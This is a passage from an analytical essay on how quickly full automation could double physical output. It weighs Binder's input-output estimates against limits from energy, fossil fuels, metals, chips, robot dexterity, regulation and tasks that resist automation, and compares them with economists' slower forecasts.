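The estimate is too fast because it assumes a single planner who knows from the first day which industries will run short and builds them up in the right order. Real investors have to discover shortages through prices, and some will hesitate to build a plant that might be in the wrong place or face too many competitors. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive at first. Higher prices would bring idle factories back into use and probably draw more people into factory work. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* worries that interest rates would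 also rise sharply, leaving people who had lost well-paid jobs unable to refinance their debts. That could turn voters against the build-out long before they saw any benefit.

Prices would still achieve part of what a planner would, since a shortage of machine tools makes it very profitable to produce more. But production responds to prices with a delay, and the first doubling lasts only a few years. Four years therefore seems closer to the fast end of the range than to the middle. Roughly five to eight years after full automation is easier to defend, unless a government organises the build-out or much of the shift towards machinery has already happened.

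Some economic models give a far slower result. The research organisation RAND used established growth theory to compare a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. GDP grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster in the second world, which RAND describes as an upper bound on the benefit. If the economy with assistive AI grew by 2% a year, the fully automated one would still take about 12 years to double. Binder objects that standard growth models combine all workers into one quantity and all equipment into another, which makes them a poor guide to an economy whose equipment reproduces itself. The objection is a good one, but the two forecasts still aren't directly comparable, because RAND measures GDP and Binder measures physical output.

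### Slow adoption, regulation and rival states

New technologies often take decades to spread. Binder replies that slow adoption would only postpone an industrial explosion, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting the date of the explosion, but less convincing for estimating how long people would have between the arrival of AGI and a robot economy. A three-year delay before a 4.3-year doubling makes the total wait 70% longer.

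Binder also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, and notes that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. A speaker in Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040* says the roadblocks people expected have not appeared so far. But this is evidence about software, which anyone with a phone can start using in minutes. Someone has to manufacture a self-driving excavator, and a building firm has to buy it, insure it and get permission to use it.

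The effect of regulation depends on whether it delays growth once or repeatedly. A three-year ban postpones everything by three years, but a rule that adds six months to every construction project works like a construction lag, so it could add more than a year and a half to the first doubling and slow the later ones too. Waiting for a permit does less harm than waiting for a half-finished factory, because the firm can apply early and hasn't yet committed its materials. Binder's argument that obstacles merely delay growth fits the temporary ban much better than the permanent rule.

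Forethought, introducing an interview with Binder, says roughly annual doubling would still be possible under "heavy regulation". This is partly right, because firms built the plants in the 2017 tables under American rules, so the figures already include the cost of complying. They also include the cost of waiting, but only at ordinary interest rates, and waiting would cost much more in an economy that could double every year or two.

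Binder accepts that regulation will slow the build-out but doubts it could prevent it. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would face a permanent temptation to resume and would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology.

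This argument is strongest over decades. In the first few years, falling behind would put a country at less of a disadvantage than Binder's figures suggest. Binder writes that a two-year head start means four times the production, which is true once output doubles every year. In the case with 50% investment and a six-month lag, a country two years ahead would have less than twice as much electricity as an otherwise identical rival, even after its second doubling. Governments might therefore have several years to negotiate before the gap became overwhelming. They might have less time if they judged the gap by weapons production, because machinery and metals grow much sooner than electricity.

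Countries also differ in how closely they could follow the planner's path. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage and could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial one. Binder's model gives one reason to take this seriously. A government that can hold down consumption, waive permits and order factories to make machine tools can come closer to the 2.4-year doubling time than one that has to persuade voters and investors. But it could also make expensive mistakes that Binder's planner never makes.

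Another commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy all this output if people remained in control, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others suggested arms races and vast ideological projects, which the commenter considered too unusual to be the normal result of economic growth. Ordinary consumer demand could absorb the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. But if people wanted those goods quickly, less output would be left for reinvestment, and growth would slow.

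## Do energy and raw materials set the limit?

Building a power station uses energy, and a fast-growing economy has to build a great many of them. The energy payback time of a power source is the time it needs to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all the panels' output went into making more panels, the power supply could grow by no more than a tenth per day:

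g ≤ 1 / energy payback time

The doubling time is therefore at least 0.693 times the payback time, or about a week in this example. The same limit applies to the rest of the economy, because every industry uses energy and can't keep growing faster than its power supply unless it keeps becoming more efficient.

In a later article in the same series, Binder extends this idea to every industry. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment and buildings take to produce enough to replace themselves, including what suppliers use along the way. Steel mills, for example, have a payback time in steel because they use machines that contain steel. The calculation again uses the 2017 tables, with robots working at emergency utilisation. It leaves out capital that exists only to serve human workers, so the economy starts from a growth rate of 1.15 a year instead of 0.79.

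| Industry | Payback time, today's energy mix | Payback time, all solar |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 30 days | 1.57 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Fastest growth of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

With today's energy mix, no single industry comes close to setting the limit. Even the slowest, oil and gas extraction, could grow at a rate of 9 per year if it depended only on itself. Running everything on today's solar panels would make electricity the main limit. Solar electricity takes 1.57 years to pay back its full production chain, about 20 times as long as machine tools and 30 times as long as steel. That alone would cap growth at 0.64 per year, and the needs of other industries would lower the cap to 0.48. The economy would then double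 in 1.4 years instead of seven months.

Solar power is a poor choice in a very fast-growing economy because its owners pay up front for 25 years of electricity. A gas plant is cheap to build for the power it produces, and its owners buy fuel as they need it. Paying up front for solar is worthwhile in an economy that grows 3% a year, but not if the same steel and electronics could have doubled within a year in some other use.

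### Growth on solar, wind or nuclear power

An appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares power sources one at a time. Binder takes cost estimates from a US government laboratory, splits each kind of plant into the steel, electronics and other goods it contains, and substitutes it for fossil power in the input-output tables. Industries that burned fuel switch to electricity. One unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel energy, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. Total demand for electricity rises by 42%.

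| Power source | Growth per year, 2023 costs | Doubling time | Growth per year, projected 2035 costs | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil baseline | 0.79 | 0.9 years | – | – |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.74 | 0.9 years |
| Wind | 0.57 | 1.2 years | 0.67 | 1.0 years |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 1.4 years | 0.51 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 1.9 years | 0.49 | 1.4 years |

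These rates assume emergency utilisation and full reinvestment, with no construction lags. Ignoring lags favours nuclear power, because reactors take far longer to build than solar farms. The all-solar rate of 0.48 in the earlier calculation is lower than the 0.61 here, although the earlier calculation starts from a faster-growing economy. The later version presumably assigns a higher cost to the solar equipment. Either way, a solar economy built with present technology seems to grow at roughly 0.4 to 0.6 a year.

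Binder's main estimate allows too little for the higher cost of power. To cover both poorer ores and more expensive power, it doubles the capital that mining needs, which lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70. But at projected 2030 costs, growth would be only 0.45 with solar and four-hour batteries, or 0.50 with nuclear. Starting from 0.45, the same construction lags would reduce growth to about 0.40, so the economy would double in 1.7 years instead of 1.2. With Binder's rate of consumption, doubling would take about three and a half years instead of 2.2.

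Even that may be optimistic. One reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough to make solar power reliable. Binder agreed, added that batteries can be expensive, and pointed to the later article, which includes a design for a cheaper kind.

At 2023 costs, adding four hours of batteries raises 1/g, the number of years the economy needs to build a second set of its capital, from 1.6 to 2.7. As a rough extrapolation, if twelve hours added three times as much, the growth rate g would fall to about 0.2 a year and the economy would take more than three years to double. At 2035 costs, it would take about two and a half years.

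A real economy could avoid some of this cost by mixing solar with wind and running gas plants at night. Factories could also do their most energy-intensive work during the day, but they would then lose part of the gain from running around the clock.

### How long fossil fuels would last

Oil would run short first. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far, or 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and equipment that exist today. Duplicating them would take 700–1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel the economy would burn during construction. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500–3,500 billion barrels, more than the recoverable oil that remains.

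Natural gas lasts longer. An economy five times as large would need about 300 trillion cubic metres of the remaining 790 trillion, and one ten times as large would need about 675 trillion. Coal would not run out at any of these sizes. Even if coal mines needed ten times as much equipment, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. Binder rules coal out because burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. That is a strong reason not to burn it, but it wouldn't physically stop a government or AI system that didn't care.

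The oil figure is best read as the point by which production methods would have to change. One of Binder's readers pointed out that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas commercially, though on a small scale. Binder replied that the claim covers only today's production methods and that many substitutes exist. Five times today's output is 2.3 doublings away, so the economy would have to replace most of its oil before the third doubling. Electric trucks and excavators could replace much of it, but they would need still more electricity.

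Costs would rise well before the oil ran out. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall to 0.58, slightly below the rate for solar without storage at 2023 costs.

### Why expensive metals matter less

Metals mostly stay in use. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in buildings, wires and machines, so doubling the economy means mining roughly as much again. Miners take the richest deposits first, and the average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. If the ore contains half as much copper, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal.

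*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these estimates of the capital that mines would need per tonne, relative to today:

| Metal | Economy twice today's size | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Rare earths (dysprosium) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Iron is the most important raw material because a fast-growing economy consists largely of steel, and iron is abundant. Ores range only from about 30% to 65% iron, so even the poorest are not much worse than the best.

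Copper could become a more serious problem at ten times today's output. By then, miners would be working ore with about 0.15% copper. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through the crystals of ordinary rock rather than concentrated in separate mineral grains that a mill can pick out. Extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Motors with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large as those with copper windings. Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, so the main cost is the electricity for smelting it, roughly 15 megawatt-hours per tonne. Using aluminium would therefore ease a copper shortage but increase demand for electricity.

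Rare earths are harder to replace. Dysprosium helps the strong magnets in electric motors keep working at high temperatures, but it occurs mixed with other rare earths that few people want. Getting enough of it could mean processing 50 to 100 times its weight in other material and throwing most of that away. Magnets made without rare earths store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. That would be a handicap in a robot's arm, where weight matters, but less of one in a factory pump.

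More expensive metals would barely slow growth, because mining accounts for only about 4% of the work that goes into new capital. Binder estimates that realistic cost increases for all metals would lower the growth rate by 0.02 per year, which adds about eight days to a doubling time of ten and a half months. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed twenty times as much capital, doubling would take only 16 days longer. If oil and gas production needed twenty times as much, doubling would take three years.

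This argument is convincing on cost but leaves out time. A new mine can take many years to get permits and start producing, and spending more on other things can't make up for a metal that hasn't arrived. Some metals could also become far more expensive than the table's estimates. A reader of Binder's article calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Manufacturers would use less gold as its price rose, but gold is fairly important in electronics.

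### A solar panel that lasts one year

The payback time of solar power is long because today's panels have to survive for decades. Binder asks how fast a power system could reproduce if engineers designed it for that purpose, using known physics and allowing for decades of further engineering. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, so using less material would help far more than making it more efficiently. Panels could use less material because one that lasts a year is good enough in an economy that doubles every few weeks.

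Binder's panel is a plastic film, much like the sheeting that farmers spread over fields, which machines would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, roughly a hundredth of the weight of an ordinary glass panel, and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it would deliver 40 watts, averaged over day and night:

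4,100,000 joules ÷ 40 watts ≈ 102,000 seconds

The panel therefore repays its own energy in a little over a day.

Delivering the power takes much more material than collecting it. If the system sends electricity 1,000 kilometres and stores enough for the night, each watt takes 0.90 megajoules to build. Cables, converters and transmission lines account for 0.57 megajoules of this, storage for 0.17 and the panel for 0.15. The system then takes about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

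Binder chooses iron-air batteries for storage, which turn iron ore into iron as they charge and let it rust as they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries, but making them takes about a tenth as much energy because iron ore is almost free.

**Factories.** Those ten days leave out the smelters and factories that make the parts. An ordinary factory spreads the energy that went into building it over decades of output. If the economy grows at a rate g, the average factory is only 1/g old, so each panel has to carry a much larger share. With g measured per day, Binder's figures give:

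154g² + 10.4g = 1

The 10.4 is the payback time in days, and the 154 reflects the energy used to build the factories, with aluminium smelters contributing the most. The solution is g = 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days. If the factories took no energy to build, the doubling time would be about 7 days.

**Delays.** Materials also take time to process, and factories take time to build. Binder estimates these delays at two to three weeks for most plants and five weeks for the hottest furnaces, which raises the power system's doubling time to 16 days. Sending power over shorter distances would reduce it to about ten days. Even if goods were also delayed by up to twelve days at every step between mine and solar field, the power system would still double within about a month.

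A factory built in three weeks is hard to believe, and Binder used Claude, an AI model, to estimate the build times and the weight of each plant. But the doubling time is surprisingly robust to changes in these estimates. If factories took a year to build, so that their materials sat unused for six months on average, a similar calculation gives a doubling time of about six weeks. Binder also calculated a doubling time of 32 days for factories that need as much equipment as today's, without the extra delays.

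The technology is less certain. Perovskite cells of this layered type have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but nobody makes them on a large scale, and they decay quickly outdoors. In a field test described in Live in the Future's *perovskite efficiency gap*, small perovskite modules lost 7–8% of their output each month, and the best one retained 78% of its output after a year. Binder's film might do worse if it protected the cells less.

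That rate of decay would ruin an ordinary solar farm, but it would lower the total output of one that doubled every 16 days by only about 5%, because most of its panels would be less than a month old. Decay would matter much more if other industries limited growth to one doubling a year, since most of the new panels would then replace old ones. The evidence for the batteries has a similar gap. Researchers have shown that a key catalyst works for hundreds of hours, but a year of service is 8,760 hours.

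Even if all of this worked, the whole economy would take months, not weeks, to double. In Binder's tables, making energy free raises the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. That would still be about three times as fast as an economy running on today's solar panels.

### Which limits would come first

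Binder's resource estimates imply roughly this order, if production methods otherwise stay as they are:

| Limit | When it would bind | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines, grid connections and permits | Before the first doubling | More factories, solar power with batteries |
| Energy storage | First few doublings, as solar replaces fuel | Cheaper batteries, gas plants at night |
| Oil | Between the first and third doublings | Electric machines, fuel from coal or gas |
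| Caesium and iodine for thin panels | Before world energy supply has doubled twice, if thin panels provide all of it | Iodine from seawater, cells without caesium |
| Copper | After the third doubling | Aluminium |
| Land for solar panels | After about eight doublings of world energy supply | Nuclear power, panels at sea |

The caesium and iodine limits are based on current reserves, which tend to grow when prices rise. The limits also assume that robots recycle the old panels. Without recycling, replacing panels that lasted one year would take the same amount of both elements again every year.

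AI data centres are already testing the energy limit. Manufacturers can make 60–70 gigawatts of gas turbines a year, but worldwide orders exceed 100 gigawatts (Reuters, *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines*, November 2026). A turbine now takes six years on average to reach an American customer. GE Vernova, one of the three largest makers, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). Siemens Energy thinks demand could stay high through 2035 (Penrod, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*, 2026).

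Gas turbine makers have been slow to expand. Orders rose 72% in 2025 (The Vanguard USA, *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*), but analysts expect production capacity to reach only 111 gigawatts by 2030 (cash.ch, *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI*). That is growth of about 14% a year, which would double capacity in roughly five years. In Epoch AI's wartime cases, tank and plane production grew at least 90% a year. Turbine makers may be holding back partly because they fear that the boom will end and leave them with idle factories. They would probably invest much more if they expected demand to keep doubling.

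But some of the causes are physical. The Oak Ridge workshop behind The Vanguard USA's report blamed a scarcity of rhenium, hafnium and other materials used in heat-resistant alloys, as well as a shortage of people skilled in precision casting and coating. Capable robots would relieve the labour shortage but would not create more rhenium.

Companies in a hurry are buying other equipment. Smaller turbines take 18 to 36 months to arrive, and some developers install more than 100 at a single site or buy converted jet engines. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for gas generators with up to 1.7 gigawatts of output, to be delivered within two years, according to National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze*. These purchases show that a determined buyer can avoid the six-year queue, but not that every buyer could. An analyst quoted by Reuters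 doubts that the second-hand market can make up for much of the delay. Air permits and grid access also delay projects.

Solar farms and batteries are growing much faster than gas. American developers planned to add 86 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Solar made up 43.4 gigawatts of this, batteries 24, wind 11.8 and gas 6.3. Gearino's *So Much Solar* (2026) found that solar was also far ahead among the plants that opened in the following months, with batteries second. The country's large batteries reached 55.7 gigawatts in September 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026). That was up 48.6% in a year, a rate that would double the battery fleet every 21 months.

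But these additions are small compared with the total power supply. The United States generates about 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. Solar farms produce around a quarter of their rated capacity over a year and wind farms around a third, so the plants planned for 2026 would add about 20 gigawatts of average output, even if the gas plants ran almost constantly. That is 4% of the total, before subtracting plants that close. Doubling the supply in four years would require adding about 125 gigawatts a year, six times as much.

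Official forecasts don't show that kind of acceleration. US regulators expect 123.6 gigawatts of new renewable capacity by August 2029, according to UA.News' *US renewables and storage added 20 times more capacity*. That is about 41 gigawatts a year, no faster than the current pace. These forecasts are based on human construction crews and ordinary demand, so they are weak evidence about what robots could build. But if full automation arrived tomorrow, the first robots would start with today's power plants and queues. Solar panels and batteries would probably supply most of the early growth, because manufacturers can deliver them years sooner than large turbines.

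## Could chips, robot hands or tasks that resist automation hold growth back?

Gas turbines make up a tiny part of the economy, yet waiting for one can delay a data centre for years. Binder's tables use averages for whole industries, but an industry that looks easy to expand may include a product that is very hard to make. Precision gearboxes for robots are one example, and advanced chips and robot hands may be others. The same problem arises with any human work that machines can't do.

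### Advanced chips

One reader of Binder's first article expected a fairly fast industrial explosion, but suspected that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips every year would be difficult with today's technology and wanted someone to analyse chips properly. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the capital in a fast-growing economy to hold it back, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and that building more plants could make up for long lead times. Even AI data centres, whose capital is about half chips, are a tiny part of the fastest-growing mix of industries. One response was that extra spending might not speed up an industry as complex as chipmaking, so chips could plausibly limit the fourth doubling even if they don't limit the first.

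If chips make up a small share of costs, the economy could afford to spend far more on them, but that doesn't mean chip production could keep up with demand. Suppose every robot needs a controller, controllers account for 0.25% of all spending, and suppliers can raise production by only 30% a year, even if buyers offer ten times the price. If other factories could double their output of robot bodies every year, they could make eight times as many after three years, but there would be only 2.2 times as many controllers.

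Binder's point about lead times works well for an economy that has been growing steadily. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, the economy becomes about six times as large in three years. If a chip plant took three years to start producing, firms would have to build for a market about six times the current size, which they could afford because chips are such a small part of the economy. But at the start of an industrial explosion, nobody would have begun those plants three years earlier. Binder also acknowledged not having studied chips in detail, and said the tables could hide the problem by counting chips within a larger industry.

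The best recent evidence comes from lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips. Every maker of the most advanced chips buys its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026) reports that ASML shipped 48 in 2025. ASML (2026) estimates that it will have the capacity to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to add 30% for 2027 and is considering another 30% for 2028. Together, these increases would bring capacity to about 110 machines a year.

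Output that grows 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years. In Binder's transition model, with half of GDP invested and six-month lags, electricity first doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. Growth of 30% a year would be fast enough for the first doubling and nearly fast enough for the second, but too slow for an economy that doubled every year.

ASML's chief executive said in October that planned supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and that some customers were interested in ordering for 2029 and even 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Chipmakers are speeding up construction of new plants because they expect demand for their own products to exceed supply until at least 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The AI boom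 is already a demand shock for this industry, but the industry has responded more slowly than manufacturers did in wartime, when output grew by at least 70% a year in all but one of Epoch AI's cases.

ASML could probably build EUV machines faster. It wants to cut the time it takes to build and test one from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. It could then make about 40% more machines in the same clean rooms, if suppliers kept up. ASML also sells upgrades that make existing machines more productive, so chip output can grow faster than the number of machines.

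Another reader of Binder's article suggested that only the most advanced chips would be hard to scale up, and older types much easier. Many older chips need deep ultraviolet machines instead. But ASML plans the same 30% increases for its immersion machines, the most advanced deep ultraviolet type, so its plans give little sign that the older technology will expand faster.

How much this matters for robots depends mainly on how much computing each one needs. By Binder's central figures, one $425,000 server with eight AI chips could control 30 robots working around the clock. Twenty million robots would need about $280 billion of servers, less than the five largest American technology firms spent on capital in 2025, so companies could run the first waves of robots on chips they already know how to get. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, which is still plausible, the servers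 would cost $28 trillion, and chips would be the main obstacle from the start.

### Hands, touch and repairs

Thousands of humanoid robots already exist, but they aren't very useful. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra leans towards blaming their "brains" more than their bodies, as she does for the slow arrival of self-driving cars. Binder goes further and writes that hardware is not the bottleneck. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion at great cost.

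Binder also points out that people with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, farm and weld with them. A clever enough controller can evidently do a lot with a crude hand, although the wearer does feel some force through the cable that moves the hook, which a robot would need a sensor to detect. Robots also wouldn't have to use tools designed for human fingers, because engineers could mount the tools directly on the arm.

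On the other side, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that engineers don't yet have sensors that can capture the touch signals behind human dexterity, so they can't collect the data to train robots on them, according to a summary of his essay by the conversation's moderator, Clara Collier. Collier also describes a common reply, which is that a robot hand could combine pressure sensors with infrared, much as self-driving cars use radar and laser sensors to make up for what their cameras can't do as well as a human eye. This seems a good answer for tasks where the robot mainly has to know whether something is slipping, but it is less convincing for feeling a cable into place behind a panel.

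Lee is at least as worried about reliability and repair. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where the company Starship was using wheeled robots to deliver lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee thinks they needed no major hardware breakthrough. He suspects that making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, that people still had to maintain them, and that the profits were small.

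A humanoid has far more parts that can fail. Lee describes a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Even with a good prototype, he expects it would take 10 to 20 years to get hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots into use. The Starship example is a reason for caution about simple robots in a low-margin business, but it is weaker evidence about a robot that could replace several factory workers, because its owner could afford many repairs.

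Recent results support Cotra and Binder on the importance of software. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the American company Figure tested its humanoids on tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. But the test doesn't show how many of the remaining failures better software could fix.

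Optimists also disagree about what is left to solve. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that expects robots to match typical human workers around the end of the decade, argues that the main obstacle is now fairly ordinary hardware engineering, not software.

Factory work gives a better idea of durability. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a Figure 02 robot loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts over eleven months, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. It ran for about 1,250 hours, or 26 hours a week, always doing the same operation. A different part, or one in an unexpected position, can make today's humanoids slow down or stop. In June 2026 Figure's next model arrived at the plant to do more varied work, sorting mixed parts from large containers onto trolleys in the right order, according to Vedomosti's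 *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026).

ZhaoFeng, a Chinese car-parts maker, has used humanoid robots for a year to load and move parts. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports a success rate above 98%, which took about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice. The robots take 35–40 seconds per loading cycle, while a skilled worker takes about 15. At a 2% failure rate, each robot would fail about once every half hour. If a person had to deal with each failure, one of the plant's 15 robots would need attention every two minutes.

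ZhaoFeng's robots have run for about 1,000 hours. Even if each robot has run that long, a machine that works half a person's yearly hours at 40% of a person's speed replaces only a fifth of a worker. Running it around the clock would raise that to 1.75 workers, compared with about four in Binder's model. At the same price, robots would then cost about two and a half times as much per worker replaced. That wouldn't rule out fast growth, because the economy in Binder's model still grows quickly when robots and computing cost ten times as much. Robots that stayed at a fifth of a worker would be a bigger obstacle, because they would cost about 20 times as much per worker replaced.

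Some results are better. In one trial at an electronics manufacturer, a G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). On another line, a G2 cut the time to tap holes in seat-belt parts from 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. Aitu, a company whose robots handle fabric, expects its machine to pay for itself in about 18 months. That would be a good investment, but it is much slower than Binder's six weeks, partly because Binder assumes a wage of $30 an hour. Aitu's general manager says the robots do individual steps well but can't yet run a whole production flow without people.

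Forecasts for the next few years vary widely. Vedomosti reports that Samsung plans to automate its factories fully or almost fully by 2030, with humanoids on the assembly lines and AI systems supervising them. City News Service reports that humanoids are not expected to weld, paint or assemble wiring in car plants for at least eight years. Conventional robots already do much of the welding and painting, so wiring is probably the more serious gap.

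Robots' poor hands might matter less if the robots became cheap and reliable. Lee accepts that such robots could do most tasks, perhaps after engineers redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. But he expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95–99% of a job, with a person to carry parts or make repairs.

### When a few tasks still need people

A person who does only 1% of a job can still limit how much gets done. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of the whole economy around such "weak links". The two Stanford economists combine the output Yᵢ of each task into total output Y:

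Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is near zero, the economy needs tasks in nearly fixed proportions, just as a car needs four wheels and one body. For any σ below 1, every task is essential, so unlimited output of some tasks can't produce unlimited output overall. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3.

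Suppose machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks, while output of the other 5% stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of:

20^(σ/(1−σ)) = 20^0.43 ≈ 3.6

Binder replies that output of the remaining tasks wouldn't stay the same, because workers whose tasks had been automated could move to them. Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks, with five on each. If machines take over 19 of the tasks, the other 95 workers can move to the last one. That task then has 100 workers instead of five, so the economy can produce twenty times as much before it runs short of workers. Binder thinks machines would probably be able to do the last task by then.

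The two results are compatible. With σ at 0.3, moving all the workers multiplies the 3.6 by 20, to give 72. Binder's figure is lower because Binder assumes that the output of every task grows at the same rate. If the last task is never automated, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at that task.

Binder's calculation assumes that everyone replaced by machines can move to the remaining work and do it as well as the people already there. The next table relaxes that assumption. Its last column uses Binder's transition path with half of GDP invested and six-month lags, followed by a doubling every 20 months.

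| Freed workers who can do the remaining task | Output before labour runs short | Approximate time to get there |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 times today's | 10 years |
| Half | 10.5 times | 9 years |
| One in five | 4.8 times | 7 years |
| One in ten | 2.9 times | 5–6 years |
| None | No growth | – |

Even if only one freed worker in ten could switch, the economy would almost triple before it ran short of workers. Binder's argument is therefore fairly robust for work that people can learn quickly, especially with an AI system giving instructions through a headset, but much weaker for skills that take years to learn. Lee points out that workers would also have to be where the jobs are, such as at a mine in Chile, and that these jobs are scattered all over the world. High wages could persuade many people, though not all, to move, but governments would have to let them in.

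The "one task in 20" also has to mean a twentieth of the work people do today. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, machines already did 81% of tasks in American private business in 2023. If people kept 5% of all tasks, that would be about a quarter of their present work, and freed workers could raise output only about fourfold. (The 81% is itself uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over.)

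Jones and Tonetti also allow labour to concentrate on the remaining tasks, so Binder's argument doesn't explain why they forecast so much slower growth. The main difference is how quickly machines take over tasks. In their simulation based on the history of American business, the share of tasks left to people initially shrinks by about 1.7% a year. At that pace, machines would need about 175 years to take over 95% of the tasks people do today. The pace increases because automation helps to produce new ideas, but growth still reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.

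They also simulate an economy in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor describes what appears to be a later version, with σ at 0.2, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest case. The basic conclusion is still that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, as Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

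Historical rates are a reasonable starting point for machines that engineers have to design one task at a time. Bayesian Investor objects that they would be a poor guide to a general-purpose robot that could learn hundreds of tasks at once, and notes that Jones and Tonetti's data stop between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect much recent AI. The post's forecast is growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

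How much growth slows also depends on which tasks resist automation. Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people will probably do for decades: calming a patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. A robot economy could build factories without most of these, and avoid most rewiring by putting up new buildings designed for machines. These tasks could hold back GDP much more than physical output. Repairing unusual faults in a chip plant would be a more serious weak link, partly because much of the know-how is unwritten.

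### What economists expect

Most economists expect much slower growth than Binder does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists from October 2025 to February 2026. They expected the American economy to grow about 2.5% a year up to 2050. They gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots can do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people can. Even if that happened, the median economist predicted growth of 3.5% a year, which would double the economy in about 20 years. The 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

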